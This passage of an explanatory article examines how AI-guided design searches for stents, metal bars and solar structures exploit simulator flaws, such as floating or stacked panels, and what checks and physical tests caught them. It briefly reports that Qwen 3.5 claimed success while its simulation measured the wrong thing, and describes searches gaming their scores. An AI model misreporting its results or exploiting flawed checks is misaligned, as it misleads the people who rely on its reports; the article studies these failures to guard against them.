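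The evidence for the stent comes only from GPT-6 Astra, in one series of development sessions and one complete run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary. The original stent was an openly published research design, and a state-of-the-art commercial one may leave less room for improvement.

People also wrote and checked the simulation set-up, and a separate experiment showed why. Six language models had to set up their own study of a metal bar, including the simulation, the objective and the limits. The best possible design was known to be a bar of uniform width. Five of the models produced a working study in most or all of their sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine, although it had improved the single crown when people supplied the set-up. In five sessions, its simulation of the starting design never ran. In the other three, the model reported success, but its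 simulation measured the wrong thing because the metal could not deform permanently, the pulling force was zero or the bar did not stretch at all.

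## Solar panels: designs that exploited simulator errors

The model that left out the pulling force on its simulated metal bar got one wrong result. A simulator error can do more damage when a search scores hundreds of designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, because the search will tend to keep any shapes that the simulator overrates.

Google researchers Brenner, Dorfman and Platt had a language model write programs that generate solar structures, and scored the structures with an optics simulator (*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, May 2026). The first search produced panels floating in mid-air. After a fix, the next search produced stacks of panels that light passed straight through.

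### From a Python function to a day's energy

A flat panel collects little energy when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on 21 June in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and a flat panel receives cos 70°, or 34%, of the light it would receive if it faced the sun. An upright panel turned towards the sun receives cos 20°, or 94%. A structure with panels at several angles can therefore collect more energy from the same area of roof. *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions* (Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues, 2011) had shown this with an "open cube", a box with no lid, covered in solar cells.

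Brenner and colleagues gave that paper to Google's coding agent Antigravity, which found the original simulation code, reproduced the main results and identified several small errors in the code. A second system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), then searched for better structures. Its language model writes a Python function that returns a list of triangular panels, each defined by the nine coordinates of its corners. The simulator scores the complete structure. The model then reads an earlier program and its results and writes a modified version. The search keeps a tree of versions, so it can also branch from older ones.

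The simulator covers one clear day, 21 June 2011. Every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, it does the following:

1. It calculates the sun's position from the date, time and location.
2. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the line hits another panel, the cell is in shadow.
3. It calculates how much light enters each lit cell and how much reflects off the surface, which depends on the angle.
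4. It follows the reflected light for one bounce, in case another panel absorbs it.

The power a panel produces from direct sunlight is

$$P = \eta\, T(\theta)\, I\, A \cos\theta.$$

*A* is the panel's unshaded area, *θ* is the angle between the sun and the direction the panel faces, *I* is the intensity of sunlight after it passes through the atmosphere, *T* is the share of light that enters the panel, and *η* is the panel's efficiency, here 12%. The simulator adds up the power over the day to get the daily energy, which is the score.

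### Panels without support

The first search found designs that seemed about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung unsupported near the top of the permitted space. Light could pass under them to other panels, whereas walls would have cast shadows.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves to every panel that shares a corner with one of them, then to the neighbours of those panels, and so on. If it can't reach every panel, the design loses most of its score.

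This rule is a rough substitute for a structural calculation. A large panel attached at a single corner would pass, although the wind might tear it off. A panel on thin poles would fail, because the design file can describe only solar panels.

### Panels that cast no shadow

With the check in place, ERA again found high-scoring designs, which contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of each other. The simulator did not treat some panels as solid when the gaps between them were very small, so it could count the same sunlight several times.

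Ray-tracing programs often have a weakness of this kind. Rounding errors can make a line that starts on a panel appear to hit that same panel, so programs commonly ignore any hit within a tiny distance of the start. Suppose the program ignores hits within 0.1 mm and two identical panels lie 0.05 mm apart. The upper panel should shade the lower one completely, but the program misses the shadow and reports twice the correct energy.

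Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping panels. They also enforced the limits of the permitted space, because some designs had reached outside it to escape shadows. After each search, Antigravity and a human expert examined the results, Antigravity wrote the patches, and they started a new search. The expert's part matters because both kinds of faulty design ran without warnings and returned plausible energy values, so someone had to look at the shapes to see what was wrong.

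### What remained after the patches

| Structure | Panel area allowed, relative to the base | Daily energy | Relative to the flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 mWh | 1.00 |
| High table | 3 | 2,012 mWh | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people | 5 | 2,265 mWh | 2.24 |
| Box open to the south | 5 | 2,331 mWh | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | Up to 20 | 2,314 mWh | 2.29 |

(The energies, in milliwatt-hours, are small because they fit a model about 3.5 cm wide.)

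The high table has upright panels facing east and west, joined by a flat roof. It collects 88.8% of the open cube's energy with 40% less material. The box open to the south has an extra wall down the middle and collects 2.9% more energy than the cube with the same area of panels. A design four times as good as the flat panel would have beaten the cube by almost 80%, so most of the apparent progress in the first search was false.

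The high table is probably the more useful result, because a 40% saving would hold up under a larger simulator error than a 2.9% gain would. But the table produces only about two thirds as much energy per square metre of panel as the flat design, so it makes sense mainly where roof space is scarce.

Brenner and colleagues suggest that the tilted waffle reached a physical limit because its many panels shade each other. But every design that meets the limit of 5 also meets the limit of 20, so the last search should have scored at least as high as the one before. It scored lower, which means it missed a better design.

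### Choosing the best of many scores

Small simulator errors can also mislead a search, even without anything as obvious as a floating panel. Suppose every design in a search is exactly as good as the open cube, but the simulator's error varies from design to design, with a standard deviation of 3%. The errors average out over all the designs, but the highest score is too high:

| Designs tried | Expected lead of the highest score over the cube |
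|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 16 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 8.2% |

The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the largest of 4 such errors is on average 1.03 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 16 is 1.77. For 200 errors, the average is about 2.75. A lead of 2.9% would mean little under these assumptions. An error that raised every score by the same percentage would be harmless because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

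Real designs also differ in quality. If their true quality varies with standard deviation *s* and the errors with standard deviation *e*, the share of the winner's lead over the average design that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

With *s* = 1% and *e* = 3%, only a tenth of the lead is real. Late in a search, the remaining designs are all about equally good, so *s* is small and the errors have more effect on the ranking.

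The more designs a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a rare, large simulator error. Suppose one design in a thousand triggers an error that doubles its score. The chance of finding at least one such design is about 1% among ten random designs, 18% among 200, and more than 99% among 5,000. That design is likely to rank first, and a search like ERA can then branch from its program and produce more designs that exploit the same error.

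Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the search had not used. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

When a simulator's errors are random, running it again can expose them. In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) had models design instruments that guide beams of neutrons, using a simulator that traces randomly chosen neutrons. They reran 230 successful designs with three new sets of random numbers. Of these designs, 80% passed all three times and 5% failed all three. Repeating an identical run of the solar simulator would not expose its error, because it would miss the same shadows again.

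### Requirements nobody wrote down

The floating panels came from a missing requirement. Optics alone doesn't rule out a panel in mid-air, just as checking only that the output is in order doesn't rule out a sorting program that returns an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar cases from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly modify and select designs. One search found a lens system that performed twice as well as two designs thought to be close to the best possible. It met every written requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

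The remedy is to add the requirement and search again, as Brenner and colleagues did. Checks of this kind can also run before the simulation. In *Autonomous agentic design for photonics*, Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026) had an agent design parts for chips that carry signals as light. The agent's checks found chemical patterns that no factory could make and regions with no electrical connection, and the agent withdrew those designs without simulating them.

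A check can find only the faults someone has thought of, so an expert should also look at the highest-scoring results. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers used a search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Its answers scored very well on a standard measure, but a specialist rejected them on sight as chaotic piles of rock.

### Errors in the calculation

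Engineers usually test for numerical errors by repeating a calculation with smaller steps or elements. Bernardi and colleagues used 100 points per panel during most of their searches and then rechecked the best structures with 10,000. Brenner and colleagues do not report a similar check of their final designs.

Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, show how much a finer calculation can change a design's score. Their task was to arrange a fixed amount of heat-conducting material in a square so that its average temperature stayed as low as possible. They proved that

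$$\Phi = \Phi_h + \lVert u - u_h \rVert^2,$$

where Φ is the true average temperature, Φₕ is the computed one, and the last term measures the error in the computed temperatures. That term can't be negative, so the computed average is never too high. A search for the lowest computed value therefore favours layouts with large errors.

One such layout was a checkerboard of material and gaps. Its computed temperature was 0.076 on the original mesh. On a mesh with 256 times as many elements it was 0.100, almost a third worse, and still rising with refinement. Pimanov and Oseledets then added an estimate of the error to the score, and the search stopped producing checkerboards.

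Smaller time steps also help when the simulated design moves. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps when a robot had fewer parts. The search found robots so small that their feet sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed the feet back out, and the repeated pushes moved the robots forward. The researchers fixed this by changing how the simulator set its time step, adding friction-like damping at the ground and requiring larger robots.

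Testing more points may not have exposed the stacked solar panels. If the simulator ignores every hit within 0.1 mm, it will miss the shadow whether it tests 100 points or 10,000. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in searches for mathematical objects. Some of the checks tested a condition such as "positive everywhere" only at selected points, and the search exploited the gaps between them.

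A law of physics can provide a check that doesn't depend on the grid. Mirrors and guides can redirect neutrons but can't concentrate them beyond a certain density, so Ding and Do could calculate a maximum intensity for some of their instruments. Their system rejects any design whose intensity exceeds this maximum by more than 10%.

The solar study could have used a similar limit, because sunlight can reach panels inside a cube only through its top and sides. For a cube of side *L*, the light that enters is

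$$I L^2 \left(|s_x| + |s_y| + s_z\right),$$

where the three numbers *s* give the direction of the sun along the cube's edges. Added up over the day with the study's own values for sunlight and efficiency, this allows about 2,600 mWh, or 2.6 times the flat panel's energy. (This calculation is not from the study.) The best patched design already reaches about 90% of that.

If the floating designs collected about four times as much daily energy as a flat panel with the same base area, they were well above the limit. Missing supports can't explain this, since even panels that really floated couldn't collect more light than enters the cube. In that case, the early designs must have had another fault, perhaps panels outside the permitted space or light that was counted twice.

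### Physics the simulator leaves out

A simulator can solve its equations accurately and still model the world incorrectly. The solar simulator includes only direct sunlight, although a real panel also collects light scattered by the sky. Using more points would not correct this omission. Another simulator could help only if it included scattered light. For the stent, Starostina and colleagues used an independent model that included the crimping step, and the improvement remained but was smaller.

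Bernardi and colleagues tested their simulator by building the open cube. They mounted small solar cells on 3D-printed frames, put them on a roof at MIT, and measured the power every 12 to 15 minutes:

| Structure | Simulated energy | Measured energy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1.01 Wh | 1.22 Wh |
| Open cube | 2.27 Wh | 2.25 Wh |
| Cube relative to flat panel | 2.25 times | 1.84 times |

The simulation was almost exactly right for the cube, but Bernardi and colleagues attribute this to errors that cancelled out. They add that differences of 5% to 15% are not uncommon even when a simulation includes the main physical effects. Since the flat panel did better than predicted, the cube's real advantage over it was smaller than the simulated one.

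This makes the new box's 2.9% gain uncertain. The box and the cube have similar shapes, and the simulator's errors may be mostly the same for both, so the ranking could still be right. Brenner and colleagues report no physical test, but one would be fairly easy at this size. Someone could print both frames, fit them with the same cells and leave them on a roof on the same day.

*RoboBuilder* (2026) made physical tests part of the design process. Agents designed robots to cross obstacles, using real motors and parts, some 3D-printed. An agent first adjusted the simulator until it matched videos of real runs. The researchers then built every design that passed in simulation. On the first two levels of the benchmark, 73% of these designs also worked in reality.

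For each failure, the agent received a video of the real robot. It changed the design and, where the video revealed a modelling error, also corrected its simulator. The success rate then rose to 93%. Some of the improvement may have come from having another attempt, but the videos also gave the agents information that the simulator could not.
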